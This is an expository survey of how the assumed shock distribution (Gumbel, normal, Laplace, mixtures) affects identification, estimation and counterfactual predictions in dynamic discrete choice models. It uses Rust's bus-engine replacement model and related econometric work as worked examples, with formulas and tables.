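The next quantity is W(x), the expected value of the best action. Write ψ_a(x) for the amount by which W(x) exceeds v(x,a). This amount depends only on F and the choice probabilities in state x. With two actions, an integral that Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2018) use in *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* leads to

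ψ_r(x) = P(a|x) Q( P(a|x) ) − ∫ Q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to P(a|x)

ψ_r also depends on F. The value difference uses Q at a single point, whereas ψ_r uses every quantile up to that point. With Gumbel shocks, ψ_a(x) is −σ log P(a|x).

Under any F with a density, the choice probabilities are the derivatives of W (*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, 2017), so the researcher must use the same distribution to explain current choices and to value future ones.

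It remains to find the period utilities. Since v(x,r) is u(x,r) plus the discounted future value, W satisfies

W(x) = u(x,r) + ψ_r(x) + β Σ p(x'|x,r) W(x')

Everything in this equation is known except W. There is one linear equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution: the discounted total of u + ψ_r for someone who takes action r forever. In Kang's version for Gumbel shocks, −σ log P(r|x) plays the part of a reward in this sum. Subtracting the discounted continuation value then gives

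u(x,a) = W(x) − ψ_a(x) − β Σ p(x'|x,a) W(x')

F enters this subtraction only through the ψ and W terms, but it affects all of them. The inferred utility of keeping an engine at 50,000 miles therefore depends on what F implies about choices at 100,000 miles, because the engine may still be in service at that mileage. If the chooser is myopic, the future terms vanish and F affects the inferred utility only through the value differences.

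With more than two actions, F also determines how the shocks move together. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, give the formula for a nested logit. In the notation used earlier, where a smaller τ means that actions in the same nest are more alike, it is

ψ_a(x) = −τσ log P(a|x) − (1 − τ)σ log P(nest of a|x)

In the earlier example, two office jobs attract 25 per cent of workers each and a manual job attracts 50 per cent. A logit with σ = 1 implies that each office job is worth 0.69 less than the manual job. A nested logit with τ = 0.2 implies a difference of only 0.14, because workers who like office work are split between two similar jobs.

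Most distributions give no such formula. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) describes a 2016 method that turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve. The researcher draws many sets of shocks from F. The program then finds the assignment of draws to actions that has the largest average shock, subject to each action a receiving a share P(a|x) of the draws.

For given choice shares, the average of v over the chosen actions is the same under every assignment of shocks to actions, so the chooser's own behaviour maximizes the average shock of the chosen action. The value differences between actions are the prices that support this assignment. Adding this average shock to the average value of the chosen actions gives W(x).

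### The result of Magnac and Thesmar

Magnac and Thesmar used this inversion to work out exactly what choice data leave undetermined. Their model has two periods, but they note that the argument extends to any finite number. The researcher fixes F, β, and the current utility and future value of a reference action. In the stationary model above, the future value follows from the reference action's utility, so the researcher doesn't have to assume it separately.

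Once the researcher fixes these things, only one set of utilities for the other actions fits the observed choices. But if the researcher fixes them differently, another set fits the same choices equally well, so no amount of choice data can distinguish between the two.

Hao and colleagues count the discount factor as unknown, along with the one number per state that the choice of zero point leaves open. For the buses, that makes 91 unknown numbers even when F is known. If F is unknown too, the researcher also lacks an entire function.

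Aguirregabiria and colleagues report that most applications of single-agent models assume a known F, a known discount factor β and a known payoff for one action. Hao and colleagues show that shape restrictions, such as requiring the payoff from a crop to rise with its profitability, can replace the last two assumptions. For a group of Iowa farmers who sometimes plant corn two years running, this restriction puts β between 0.681 and 0.848, below the range of 0.9 to 0.99 that most studies assume. But the calculation starts from ψ, so the range for β still depends on the assumed F.

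### What this means for testing F

Suppose a researcher lets the cost of keeping an engine take any value in each of the 90 intervals, and estimates the model once with Gumbel shocks and once with normal shocks. Both versions match the replacement rate in every interval, so their log-likelihoods are identical and the researcher learns nothing about F by comparing them. More generally, Norets and Takahashi state that without restrictions on utility, choice probabilities do not rule out any distribution that has a density.

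Models with different shock distributions can differ in fit only after the researcher restricts the utility function, for instance by making costs linear in mileage. Any such comparison tests the shock distribution F and the restriction together, so if the logit fits better than the model with normal shocks, either the shocks are closer to Gumbel or the true costs are not linear.

Even a correct restriction leaves much of F undetermined when there are finitely many states. If the researcher knew every value difference in the bus model, the replacement rates would reveal the distribution of the shock difference at no more than 90 points, and its shape between and beyond them would remain unknown. For this reason, Magnac and Thesmar note that a parametric utility function cannot identify F when the states are discrete. Other data, such as a state variable that varies continuously, can reveal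 more of F.

According to Buchholz and colleagues, many researchers responded to this result by leaving utilities free and fixing F, usually so that choices follow a logit. Buchholz and colleagues instead specify the form of the utilities and leave F free. They argue that a flexible utility function can make the assumed distribution harmless in a static model but not in a dynamic one, where F also describes what people expect from their future choices.

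In a dynamic model, as in a static one, the assumed shock distribution F does not affect fit when the utility function is unrestricted, because the utilities can adjust to offset the choice of F. That choice does affect what the utilities mean in a dynamic model, because they include a correction for unobserved future shocks.

The better approach depends on what the researcher knows. An engineer may have good reasons to think that running costs rise steadily with mileage, but it is hard to think of a comparable reason to believe that extreme shocks follow one formula rather than another.

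### Where the distributions part

With two actions and Gumbel shocks, the difference between the shocks has a logistic distribution. The table compares it with a normal and a Laplace distribution of the same variance. The Laplace has a sharp peak and long tails. Each entry shows how much less an action must be worth than its alternative to be chosen with the given probability, in units where the logistic has σ = 1.

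| Probability of the action | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.32 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 4.22 | 5.02 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 5.61 | 7.97 |

For probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the utility differences inferred from the logistic, Laplace and normal distributions differ by at most about 0.35. At a probability of 0.001, they differ by up to 2.37. Each tenfold drop in probability adds about 2.3 units in the logistic tail and 2.95 in the Laplace tail. In the normal tail, each further drop adds less, because large normal shocks are so rare that a modest disadvantage makes an action very unlikely.

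The distributions would still disagree if we scaled them by something other than equal variance, because rescaling does not change the ratio of one value difference to another. The value difference at a choice probability of one in a thousand is 3.1 times the difference at one in ten under the logistic, 2.4 times under the normal and 3.9 times under the Laplace.

The tails can also change the shape of the inferred cost function. Suppose a myopic Zurcher replaces engines with probability 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 at four equally spaced mileages. The researcher would infer the following increases in running cost between successive mileages.

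| Change in replacement probability | Logistic | Normal | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 2.31 | 1.39 | 2.95 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.40 | 1.90 | 2.95 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.20 | 2.32 | 2.06 |

If we assume that the differences between shocks are logistic, the inferred running costs rise in nearly a straight line. If we assume normal differences, the costs rise faster and faster, and with Laplace differences the rise slows at the end. A finding that ageing engines deteriorate at an increasing rate would therefore be a consequence of the assumed distribution.

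### A worker who almost always stays

In the simplest dynamic case, there is a single state, and each period a worker either stays in a job or leaves for good. Leaving is worth zero apart from its shock, the discount factor β is 0.95, and the worker stays with probability 0.999. Hotz and Miller illustrate their method with the same kind of decision, a couple's irreversible choice of when to be sterilized. An action that ends the decision problem simplifies the inversion because its value does not depend on later behaviour.

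Under logistic differences, the value of staying is 6.907. The expected value of the best action is slightly higher, at 6.908, because the worker can leave when the shocks make leaving better. The period utility of staying is therefore 6.907 − 0.95 × 6.908, or 0.34. Under normal differences, the two values are 5.605 and 5.606, and the period utility is 0.28. The value of staying differs by 1.30 between the two cases, but the period utility differs by only 0.06, because the value adds up many periods of work. Both the value of staying and the period utility are 19 per cent lower under normal differences.

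The next table repeats the calculation for workers who leave more often.

| Probability of staying | Period utility, logistic | Period utility, normal | Period utility, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.66 | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 0.999 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

F affects the top and bottom rows for different reasons. At a probability of 0.5, staying and leaving are equally valuable under all three distributions, so the inferred utilities differ only because each distribution implies a different gain from being able to choose again next period. At 0.999, the chance to leave is worth about 0.001 or less, and the inferred utilities differ almost entirely because each distribution implies a different gap in value between staying and leaving.

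In the second row the two effects almost cancel, so even the sign of the utility depends on F. A researcher who assumed Laplace differences would conclude that the job is slightly unpleasant on average and that people stay for the chance of a good shock later. The utilities in that row differ little across distributions, but they are also close to zero, so a claim such as "workers dislike this job" would rest only on the assumed distribution.

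The assumed shock distribution affects predictions more than it affects the inferred utilities. Suppose the researcher knows the spread of the shocks in money, so that a permanent pay cut is worth 0.1 units under every distribution. Among workers who now leave with probability 0.1 per cent, the predicted leaving rate after the cut is 0.7 per cent if the shock differences are logistic, 1.8 per cent if they are normal and 0.4 per cent if they are Laplace. The largest prediction is more than four times the smallest, even though all three models fit the original behaviour perfectly.

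### Rare actions and restrictive utility functions

When an action is rare, the researcher has to rely on the tail of F, where the distributions disagree most and data are scarcest. If one worker in 1,000 leaves instead of two, the inferred value of staying rises by 0.69 if the shock differences are logistic, 0.38 if they are normal and 0.89 if they are Laplace. If nobody leaves, the inferred value is infinite under all three.

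In the standard example, Zurcher replaced an engine in only about 0.8 per cent of the monthly observations on the 1975 GMC buses, so most of what a researcher infers about their running costs comes from small replacement probabilities.

The length of a period matters for the same reason. An action with a 10 per cent chance in a year has a chance of about 0.9 per cent in a month if the monthly rate is constant. The value differences inferred under normal and Laplace shocks are 0.26 apart in the yearly model and 0.88 apart in the monthly model. A shorter period may describe the timing of decisions better, but it makes the inferred value difference depend more on the tails. This effect is easy to overlook because the length of a period usually comes from how the records were kept.

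When the utility function is restricted, an error in the tail of F also affects the fit for common actions. With unrestricted utilities and a myopic chooser, the error distorts the inferred utility only in states where an action is rare. If the chooser is forward-looking, the inferred utilities in other states can change too, but the model still reproduces every choice probability. If costs must be linear in mileage, two parameters have to account for all the states, so an error in some states changes the fit in the others.

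Suppose that, for the four mileages above, the researcher assumes normal differences and draws a straight cost line that matches the replacement probabilities of 1 and 10 per cent at the two middle mileages. The model then predicts a probability of 0.04 per cent at the lowest mileage, where the true figure is 0.1 per cent, and 41 per cent at the highest, where it is 50 per cent. Maximum likelihood would spread the errors over all four mileages, giving more weight to those with more observations. Data from nearly new engines, which Zurcher hardly ever replaces, could then change the predicted replacement rate for old ones.

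If the shock differences are logistic, a linear cost function fits all four probabilities almost exactly. This fit would be good evidence for the logistic distribution if the researcher had independent grounds, such as workshop accounts, for believing that costs are linear. If the researcher assumed linear costs only for convenience, the fit doesn't favor the logistic distribution, because normal shocks with accelerating costs explain the same choices equally well.

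## Testing the Gumbel assumption and re-estimating with other distributions

Unrestricted utilities can fit the same choices under any shock distribution F, so testing F requires outside knowledge of how the value differences between actions vary. Sometimes this knowledge comes from a payoff that changes by a known amount without affecting the future. More often, the researcher has to assume a formula for utility, preferably with a state that varies continuously.

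### Payoffs that change by a known amount

Suppose the workshop offers Zurcher a rebate on rebuilt engines and draws the amount independently each month. Because the current rebate doesn't help him predict later ones, a rebate of R dollars raises the value of replacing an engine by exactly R and does not affect the value of keeping it. Suppose also that, at some mileage, he replaces 1 per cent of engines without a rebate and 10 per cent with a rebate of R. With a rebate of 2R, he will replace 41 per cent if the differences between shocks are normal, 55 per cent if they are logistic and 75 per cent if they are Laplace.

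If the researcher already knew the first two rates precisely, 200 decisions at the doubled rebate would usually be enough to tell these distributions apart. The comparison does not require knowing the running costs or the discount factor.

Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because the rebate affects current utility but not what happens next. Le-Yu Chen's 2017 method relies on such variables and works with more than two actions. Buchholz and colleagues say its estimators resemble those for one-off choices. The restriction fails if a high rebate this month makes another one likely next month, since the rebate would then also change the value of waiting.

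Aguirregabiria (2007), in *Another Look at the Identification of Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, uses an observed outcome such as earnings and assumes that utility is linear in earnings, given the other observed states. For example, in the last period of a worker's career, when the future no longer matters, the share of otherwise similar workers who keep working at each level of pay traces out F in units of money. But if an extra dollar matters less to better-paid workers, the researcher will mistake this for a feature of F.

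Aguirregabiria proves that the data can identify how a policy changes behaviour and welfare without recovering the whole utility function, provided the researcher knows the policy's effect on payoffs in units of the outcome. He applies the method to pension reforms, using data on male blue-collar workers in Sweden. A researcher can also use the method to test a parametric model, by checking whether that model gives the same predictions. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, the version he published in 2010 proves that F, the distribution of the shocks, is identified in models with two actions and a finite horizon.

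*Nonparametric identification of dynamic decision processes with discrete and continuous choices* (Blevins, 2014) combines continuous states with a continuous choice. In one example, a firm decides whether to run a plant and then how much to produce. It learns part of its production cost only after deciding to run the plant, and output must rise strictly with the productivity shock. Bruneel-Zupanc drops the timing assumption. Blevins proves that F is identified but offers no estimator, since the data requirements are often prohibitive. His result is useful for checking what kind of variation a parametric model needs.

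### A utility formula and a continuous state

Buchholz and colleagues do not need a rebate or an observed outcome. They assume two actions and a utility that is a weighted sum of known functions of the state, with unknown weights. At least one state variable must vary continuously. Their estimator has four steps:

1. Estimate the choice probability in each state from choices in similar states, and average the discounted future states that follow each action.
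2. Solve a linear equation for the quantile function Q of the shock differences. The solution depends on the unknown utility weights, but the equation determines everything else about Q over the range of observed choice probabilities.
3. Use this solution to adjust each state variable for its effect on future payoffs. The dynamic choice then looks like a one-off choice that depends on a weighted sum of the adjusted variables.
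4. Estimate the weights, up to scale, from how steeply the choice probability changes with each adjusted variable.

The researcher never has to solve the model for trial values of the weights. In simulations with 1,000 observations and true weights of −1 and −2, the estimates averaged −1.02 and −1.95, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.22. However, the simulated shocks were Gumbel, so the simulations did not test how well the method works under other distributions.

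The method does not work for Rust's bus model. It requires one adjusted variable to vary while the others stay fixed, which is impossible there because they all depend on mileage.

Buchholz and colleagues apply it to New York taxi drivers, who decide after each ride whether to end their shift. The data cover 44,090 rides in February 2012 and include the driver's earnings and hours so far as the observed states. The estimated probability of stopping is mostly between 5 and 25 per cent, so only that part of the shock distribution can be estimated from the data. This is enough to explain the observed choices, because the unknown part below 5 per cent adds the same constant to the value of every state. But if a new tax made drivers stop after half of their rides, predicting its effects would require quantiles that cannot be estimated from these data. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

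### How much the bus data can reveal

Larsen, Oswald and colleagues (2012), in *A test of the extreme value type I assumption*, tested the Gumbel assumption on the bus data by allowing for more flexible distributions, which required numerical integration. They could not reject Gumbel shocks in most specifications of Rust's model.

This result is reassuring only if the test would probably have rejected a wrong distribution. One way to judge this is by how well the same data separate other models. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2023) repeated Rust's comparison of a myopic Zurcher with one whose monthly discount factor is 0.9999. Ferrall also corrected an error in how Rust's code, and later Larsen and colleagues' code, recorded mileage after a replacement. The error affected 60 of 8,156 bus-months and hardly changed the test results.

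| Buses | Bus-months | Gain in log-likelihood from a forward-looking model | p-value against myopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups 1–3 | 3,864 | 2.4 | 0.029 |
| Group 4 (the 37 GMC buses from 1975) | 4,292 | 1.9 | 0.052 |
| All groups | 8,156 | 6.5 | 0.0003 |

For the 1975 buses, the estimated running cost is 31 times larger if Zurcher is myopic than if he is forward-looking, yet a test on these buses narrowly fails to reject myopia at the 5 per cent level. Pooling all the buses gives much stronger evidence against myopia, but it assumes that every group has the same costs and mileage patterns. Estimating the two samples separately raises the log-likelihood by 43 and adds only four parameters.

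The shape of the shock distribution is probably even harder to detect. Suppose Zurcher is myopic, his costs are linear and the shock differences are logistic. Suppose also that he replaces 0.1, 0.5 and 2.4 per cent of engines each month at three equally spaced mileages. With 1,700, 1,600 and 1,000 bus-months at these mileages, he would make about 34 replacements, close to the 33 in the data for the 1975 buses.

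A researcher who wrongly assumed normal differences and fitted the best straight cost line would, on average, get a log-likelihood about 0.04 lower than with the correct distribution. A gap of 2 would require about 55 times as much data. Laplace differences would be even harder to rule out, because for rare actions their tail has almost the same shape as the logistic tail.

The failure to reject Gumbel shocks is therefore weak evidence for them. It is also not evidence on whether shocks are independent across actions, because independence cannot be tested in a model with only two actions.

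### Mixtures of Gumbel distributions

Norets and Shimizu developed a method for estimating F with any number of actions. They assume a formula for utility but do not require a continuous state or an exclusion restriction. When the data cannot determine F, the method produces many combinations of utilities and distributions that fit.

They replace the single Gumbel distribution with a mixture. In every period, chance first selects a component k with probability w_k. The shocks then follow independent Gumbel distributions with scale σ_k and an average μ_k(a) for each action. In the simplest version, the choice probabilities are averages of softmax probabilities:

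P(a|x) = Σ w_k exp( [ v(x,a) + μ_k(a) ]/σ_k ) / Σ exp( [ v(x,a') + μ_k(a') ]/σ_k )

The first sum runs over components, and the sum in the denominator runs over actions. The value of a state is an average of log-sum values:

W(x) = Σ w_k σ_k log Σ exp( [ v(x,a) + μ_k(a) ]/σ_k )

Both integrals still have formulas, so solving the model takes about as much work as solving a dynamic logit.

For example, suppose the shocks are small in half of all months (σ = 0.5) and large in the other half (σ = 2). If keeping an engine is worth 2 units more than replacing it, the replacement probability is 14 per cent, compared with 12 per cent in a logit with σ = 1. If keeping it is worth 6 units more, the replacement probability is 2.4 per cent, compared with 0.25 per cent in the logit. The mixture makes rare actions much more likely without greatly changing the probabilities of other actions.

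Mixtures can also relax independence across actions. One component could make both office jobs attractive and another could make the manual job attractive. If an office job closed, most of its workers would then move to the other office job, as in the earlier example with two groups of workers. Unlike the permanent types in that example, a person's component changes at random from period to period.

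Norets and Shimizu prove that, with finitely many states, some finite mixture exactly reproduces the choice probabilities from any shock distribution that has a finite mean and a density that is positive everywhere. For the bus model, reproducing them exactly could take 182 components, but a few are usually enough for a good approximation.

They estimate the mixture with Bayesian simulation:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and a dynamic logit. Fix the intercepts and one utility coefficient at their logit values to set the zero point and unit, and leave the averages and scales of the shocks free.
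2. Choose prior distributions for the remaining coefficients and the mixture. The prior on the number of components makes large numbers unlikely.
3. Propose adding or removing one component, with equal probability. Accept or reject the proposal at random, with acceptance more likely if the change improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.
4. Keep the number of components fixed and update all the other parameters, using the slope of the likelihood to find plausible new values. This requires solving the Bellman equation repeatedly.
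5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. For each saved set of utilities and shocks, solve the model again under the new policy and record the prediction.

Norets and Shimizu report the average of the recorded predictions and a 95 per cent posterior interval. When the data do not determine F, this interval depends on the prior even in very large samples. They therefore also report an interval for the identified set, which contains every prediction consistent with the choice probabilities. To compute this second interval, they keep the draws whose choice probabilities are close enough to the estimated ones and take the lowest and highest predictions from those draws.

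In their version of the model, they fix one action's shock at zero, so with a single component the differences between shocks are Gumbel, whereas in the logit they are logistic. The number of components therefore does not test the logit in this version.

### A simulation of free doctor visits

Norets and Shimizu tested the method on a model from Donna Gilleskie's 1998 study of medical care. In each period of an illness, a worker decides whether to see a doctor and whether to stay home from work, so there are four possible actions. The observed states are the length of the illness and the numbers of earlier visits and absences.

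A simulation generated one data set with 100 people and 8 periods. The shocks came from a mixture of two components, one with a scale almost six times as large as the other. The simulation then predicted the average number of doctor visits if visits became free.

| | Visits at the current price | Visits when free |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.49 | 2.31 |
| Logit estimate | 1.35 | 1.70 |
| Logit 95% interval | 1.15 to 1.55 | 1.46 to 1.94 |
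| Mixture estimate | 1.37 | 1.72 |
| Mixture 95% posterior interval | 1.17 to 1.58 | 1.28 to 2.18 |
| Mixture 95% interval for the identified set | 0.99 to 1.84 | 1.10 to 3.99 |

The logit interval includes the true number of visits at the current price but excludes the true number when visits are free. A researcher who checked only the logit's fit to current behaviour would not have detected this error.

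The mixture and the logit both predict that free care adds about 0.35 visits, when the true increase is 0.82. Allowing for other distributions widened the uncertainty but did not correct the estimate. The mixture's posterior interval still misses the true value, and only the interval for the identified set includes it. This was a single simulated sample, so it does not show how often each interval would miss.

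Norets and Shimizu also ran the simulation with Gumbel shocks, where the true number of visits when free was 1.64. The logit estimated 1.67, with an interval from 1.43 to 1.91, and the mixture estimated 1.74, with an identified-set interval from 1.18 to 3.29. The logit was correct and more precise. A researcher with real data does not know which of the two simulations is closer to the truth, so the narrower interval is no reason to prefer the logit.

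The upper end of the identified-set interval is sensitive to the prior. In the simulation with mixture shocks, two other reasonable priors raised it from 3.99 to 4.97 and 5.16. With Gumbel shocks, the same changes moved it from 3.29 to 3.77 and 2.17. In theory, the prior should stop mattering as the sample grows, but in practice the upper end depends on a few extreme draws. Norets and Shimizu consider their findings robust because the intervals still include the true value. A health insurer that needed an upper limit on costs should still try several priors.

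### An order for re-estimation

Gumbel shocks are still the default in new work. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) allows for hidden types of market but assumes the shocks are Gumbel. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) also assumes Gumbel shocks, although it lists the Gumbel formula separately from the weaker assumption that shocks are independent and identically distributed. A researcher who wants to know whether the distribution matters will usually have to re-estimate the model with another distribution.

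The easiest check uses only the original logit and compares the choice probabilities in the data with those the model predicts under the new policy. If the policy makes a rare action common, or a common one rare, the prediction depends heavily on the shape of F. The shape usually matters less if all the probabilities stay between about 10 and 90 per cent.

With more than two actions, a nested logit is a good next step. *When do firms sell high durability products?* (2025) uses one for light bulbs, arguing that incandescent bulbs are closer substitutes for each other than for compact fluorescent ones. The model also lets tastes vary between people, but the paper argues that this alone would not capture the substitution pattern. The ordinary logit with varying tastes is a special case, so the estimated nesting parameters show whether the groups matter.

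For a model with two actions, the researcher can then try normal and Laplace distributions for the difference between the two shocks. With more actions, a few mixtures with fixed components are easier to compute than correlated normal shocks. One mixture could have occasional large shocks, and another could make similar actions attractive at the same time. Norets and Shimizu suggest fixed mixtures for games between firms, where estimating the mixture is difficult because the same shocks may be consistent with several equilibria. With each fixed mixture, the model takes about as long to estimate as a logit.

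Each alternative distribution requires new utility estimates as well as a new prediction. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that the assumed distribution affects both. If the researcher changed the distribution only for the prediction, the old utilities and new shocks would no longer reproduce the observed choices, and part of the predicted policy effect would come from this mismatch.

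If the predictions differ enough to affect a decision, the mixture itself is worth estimating. In the medical example, this took 20,000 rounds of simulation. A researcher who does not want to rely on a fitted distribution can compute bounds instead.

The researcher should report the prediction and log-likelihood under every distribution tried, and the number of times people took each rare action. Utilities should be expressed in money or as ratios so that readers can compare them across distributions. If two models differ by less than about 2 points of log-likelihood, the researcher should report both predictions instead of choosing the better-fitting one. For an estimated mixture, the researcher should report the identified-set interval next to the posterior interval, and include results for at least one other prior.

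## Bounding the answer when the shock distribution is left open

Researchers can compute the identified set, which runs from the lowest to the highest prediction under any shock distribution F that reproduces the observed choices. Re-estimating a model with a few other distributions shows only how much the prediction varies among those few, and the true F may not be one of them.

In the rebate example, where a rebate of R raised Zurcher's replacement rate from 1 to 10 per cent, the three distributions gave predictions from 41 to 75 per cent for a rebate of 2R. If F can have any shape, the data imply only that the rate will be above 10 per cent. If F is symmetric with a single peak, its density rises until the replacement rate reaches 50 per cent, so the second R must add at least the 9 percentage points that the first did. The rate is then between 19 and 99 per cent. One more observation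 would narrow the range much more than this assumption about shape does. If a rebate of 3R had once led him to replace 60 per cent of engines, the rate at 2R would have to lie between 10 and 60 per cent whatever the shape of F.

In a dynamic model, the shock distribution F also determines how much the chooser expects to gain from future choices, so the researcher has to search over utilities, future values and distributions together.

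### Replacing the distribution with two numbers per state

Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, solved this problem for models with two actions and finitely many observed states. They keep additive separability and conditional independence, fix the discount factor and assume that F is the same in every state. Otherwise, they require only that the difference between the two shocks have a mean of zero and a density that is positive everywhere.

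The method works because the model uses F at only a few points. Let P(x) be the probability that Zurcher keeps an engine at mileage x, and let Q again be the quantile function of the shock difference. The choice probabilities then depend on F only through two numbers for each mileage:

q(x) = Q( P(x) ) and A(x) = ∫ Q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to P(x)

Both come from the earlier inversion of choice probabilities into utilities.

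Norets and Tang prove exactly which lists of numbers can come from some F. Take two mileages, 1 and 2, whose choice probabilities are next to each other when sorted, with P(1) below P(2). The numbers must satisfy

q(1) < [ A(2) − A(1) ] / [ P(2) − P(1) ] < q(2)

The middle term is the average shock difference between the two quantiles, so it must lie between them. For example, suppose the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9 and the quantiles are 0 and 2.2. A logistic distribution gives an average of 0.92, but other distributions can give any value between 0 and 2.2. Similar conditions apply below the lowest quantile and above the highest.

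For the buses, 180 numbers therefore replace an unknown function. Given the choice and transition probabilities, the Bellman equation is linear in these numbers and the utilities, so a linear program can check whether any F makes a proposed set of utilities consistent with the data.

To bound a prediction, the researcher proposes a replacement rate for every mileage under the new policy. The linear program checks whether one set of utilities and one F can produce both the observed rates and the proposed ones. If so, the proposal belongs to the identified set. Trying every combination of 90 rates is impractical, so Norets and Tang explore the set by random simulation.

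### Wide ranges for costs, narrow ranges for behaviour

Norets and Tang applied the method to Rust's bus model, using choice probabilities they generated with Gumbel shocks. Even when they required costs to be linear in mileage, the identified set included cost parameters five times as large as the true ones. Without this requirement, it included payoffs that differed from the true ones by a factor of more than 1,000.

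They also predicted replacement rates after a change in how quickly the buses accumulate mileage. For most mileages, the identified set for these rates was small compared with the sampling error in a data set of realistic size.

Costs can be uncertain even when predicted behaviour is not, because a different F can offset a change in costs. Predictions are also more precise when the data cover many mileages. If the new value difference at some mileage lies between those at two mileages in the original data, the new replacement rate must lie between the two observed rates, as in the example with a rebate of 3R. F matters much more when the new value difference lies outside the observed range. This probably explains why the identified set was small for most mileages but not all.

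A researcher could therefore predict replacements on a new bus route fairly well without knowing F, but should not report the running cost as if choices alone determined it. The prediction still assumes that costs are linear and that neither the replacement cost nor F changes with mileage. Norets and Tang say that if F can change with mileage, the remaining restrictions seem too weak to be useful in applied work, which is a serious limitation if the shocks vary more at higher mileage.

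To allow for sampling error, Norets and Tang repeat the calculation for many plausible sets of choice probabilities and combine the resulting ranges. This step needs a prior distribution, and an apparently neutral one can be misleading. Replacement rates rise with mileage in the model, so a researcher might draw 90 rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and sort them. The highest rate would then average 0.99 before any data are used. Norets and Tang use a more flexible prior to avoid this.

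### Distributions close to the Gumbel

In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Timothy Christensen and Benjamin Connault develop a method that works with any number of actions and can also bound welfare. The method starts from the distribution the researcher assumed and allows F to move gradually away from it.

They measure the distance between the two distributions with a divergence. Let m(ε) be the density of F at the shocks ε, divided by the Gumbel density there. The divergence is

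D(F) = E[ φ( m(ε) ) ]

where the average is over Gumbel shocks and φ is a convex function that equals zero when m = 1. A common choice is φ(m) = m log m − m + 1, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If F makes half of all draws 50 per cent more likely and the other half 50 per cent less likely, this divergence is 0.13. The neighbourhood of size δ contains every F with a divergence of at most δ.

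The Gumbel distribution's right tail is too long for the Kullback–Leibler version of the method, so Christensen and Connault switch to a quadratic φ where m is above 2.72. They call the result a hybrid divergence.

The calculation has two nested steps:

1. Fix the utilities. Among all distributions in the neighbourhood, find the one that gives the lowest prediction while reproducing the observed choices and satisfying the Bellman equation before and after the policy change.
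2. Repeat the first step for other utilities and keep the lowest prediction. Then do the same for the highest.

The first step is a search over functions, but it reduces to a search over a fixed list of numbers because every constraint is an average over the shocks. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distribution that gives the lowest prediction is a reweighted version of the original one:

m(ε) is proportional to exp( −[ k(ε) + Σ λ_j g_j(ε) ]/η )

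Here the prediction is the average of k(ε), and each constraint fixes the average of one g_j(ε). The unknowns are η and one λ_j for each constraint, so their number stays the same as δ grows. Draws that raise the prediction get less weight, and the λ terms adjust the weights so that F still fits the data. This inner problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* gives computing times for a version of the bus model. The inner problem has 272 constraints, of which 90 are for choice probabilities, 2 for the means of the shocks and 180 for the Bellman equations before and after the change. Moving the Bellman equations to the outer step leaves 92 constraints and cuts the time for one inner problem from 12 seconds to 0.2 seconds at δ = 0.1. The outer search over utilities is not convex, so the researcher should start it from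 several points.

As δ grows, the bounds approach the widest range that the model and data allow, provided the original distribution gives positive density to all possible shocks. The smallest δ at which some F fits the data measures how far the shocks must be from Gumbel to reconcile the utility formula with the observed choices.

This minimum can be infinite if nobody took some action in some state, since the model gives every action a positive probability. Christensen and Connault suggest using the fitted Gumbel model's choice probabilities instead of the raw frequencies. The 1975 GMC buses had so few replacements that a researcher would have to do something like this. But the bounds then leave out any error in the Gumbel model's fit to current behaviour.

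### Bounds on the effect of an entry subsidy

The 2019 draft of *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* applies the method to the firm that enters and leaves a market, with an entry subsidy of 0.9. The table shows the probability that a firm outside the market enters, and the approximate δ at which each bound stops changing.

| | High demand | Medium demand |
|---|---|---|
| Without the subsidy | 0.936 | 0.875 |
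| With the subsidy, Gumbel shocks | 0.950 | 0.903 |
| Lowest prediction with the subsidy | 0.936 (δ = 0.025) | 0.875 (δ = 0.05) |
| Highest prediction with the subsidy | 1 (δ = 0.15) | below 1 (δ = 0.05) |

The observed choices are therefore consistent with a subsidy that has no effect on entry. When demand is high, they are also consistent with one that makes every firm enter.

A distribution can produce these extremes without differing much from the Gumbel. With medium demand, the Gumbel model's predicted effect comes from the 2.8 per cent of draws for which the subsidy changes the firm's decision. A distribution with almost no draws in that range predicts almost no effect, even if it is similar to the Gumbel everywhere else. At the other extreme, the firms that stay out could all have shocks just short of what would make them enter, so a small subsidy would bring them all in. Both distributions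 seem contrived, since nothing suggests that real shocks have a gap or a spike exactly where the subsidy takes effect.

Part of the range may also reflect uncertainty about the scale of the shocks. The example fixes the scrap value at 10, but the scrap value cannot be identified separately from the entry and fixed costs using choices alone, so fixing it does not determine how large a subsidy of 0.9 is relative to the shocks. Anyone computing such bounds should fix the scale separately, preferably using a payoff whose monetary value is known.

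### Why small changes are a poor guide to large ones

A quicker approach is to calculate how fast the bounds move when δ is close to zero. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness"*, define a local sensitivity s such that, for very small δ, the bounds are approximately

prediction ± √(s·δ)

In models where the data determine the utilities once F is fixed, the researcher can estimate s from the original results without searching over distributions, so s is easy to report next to any prediction.

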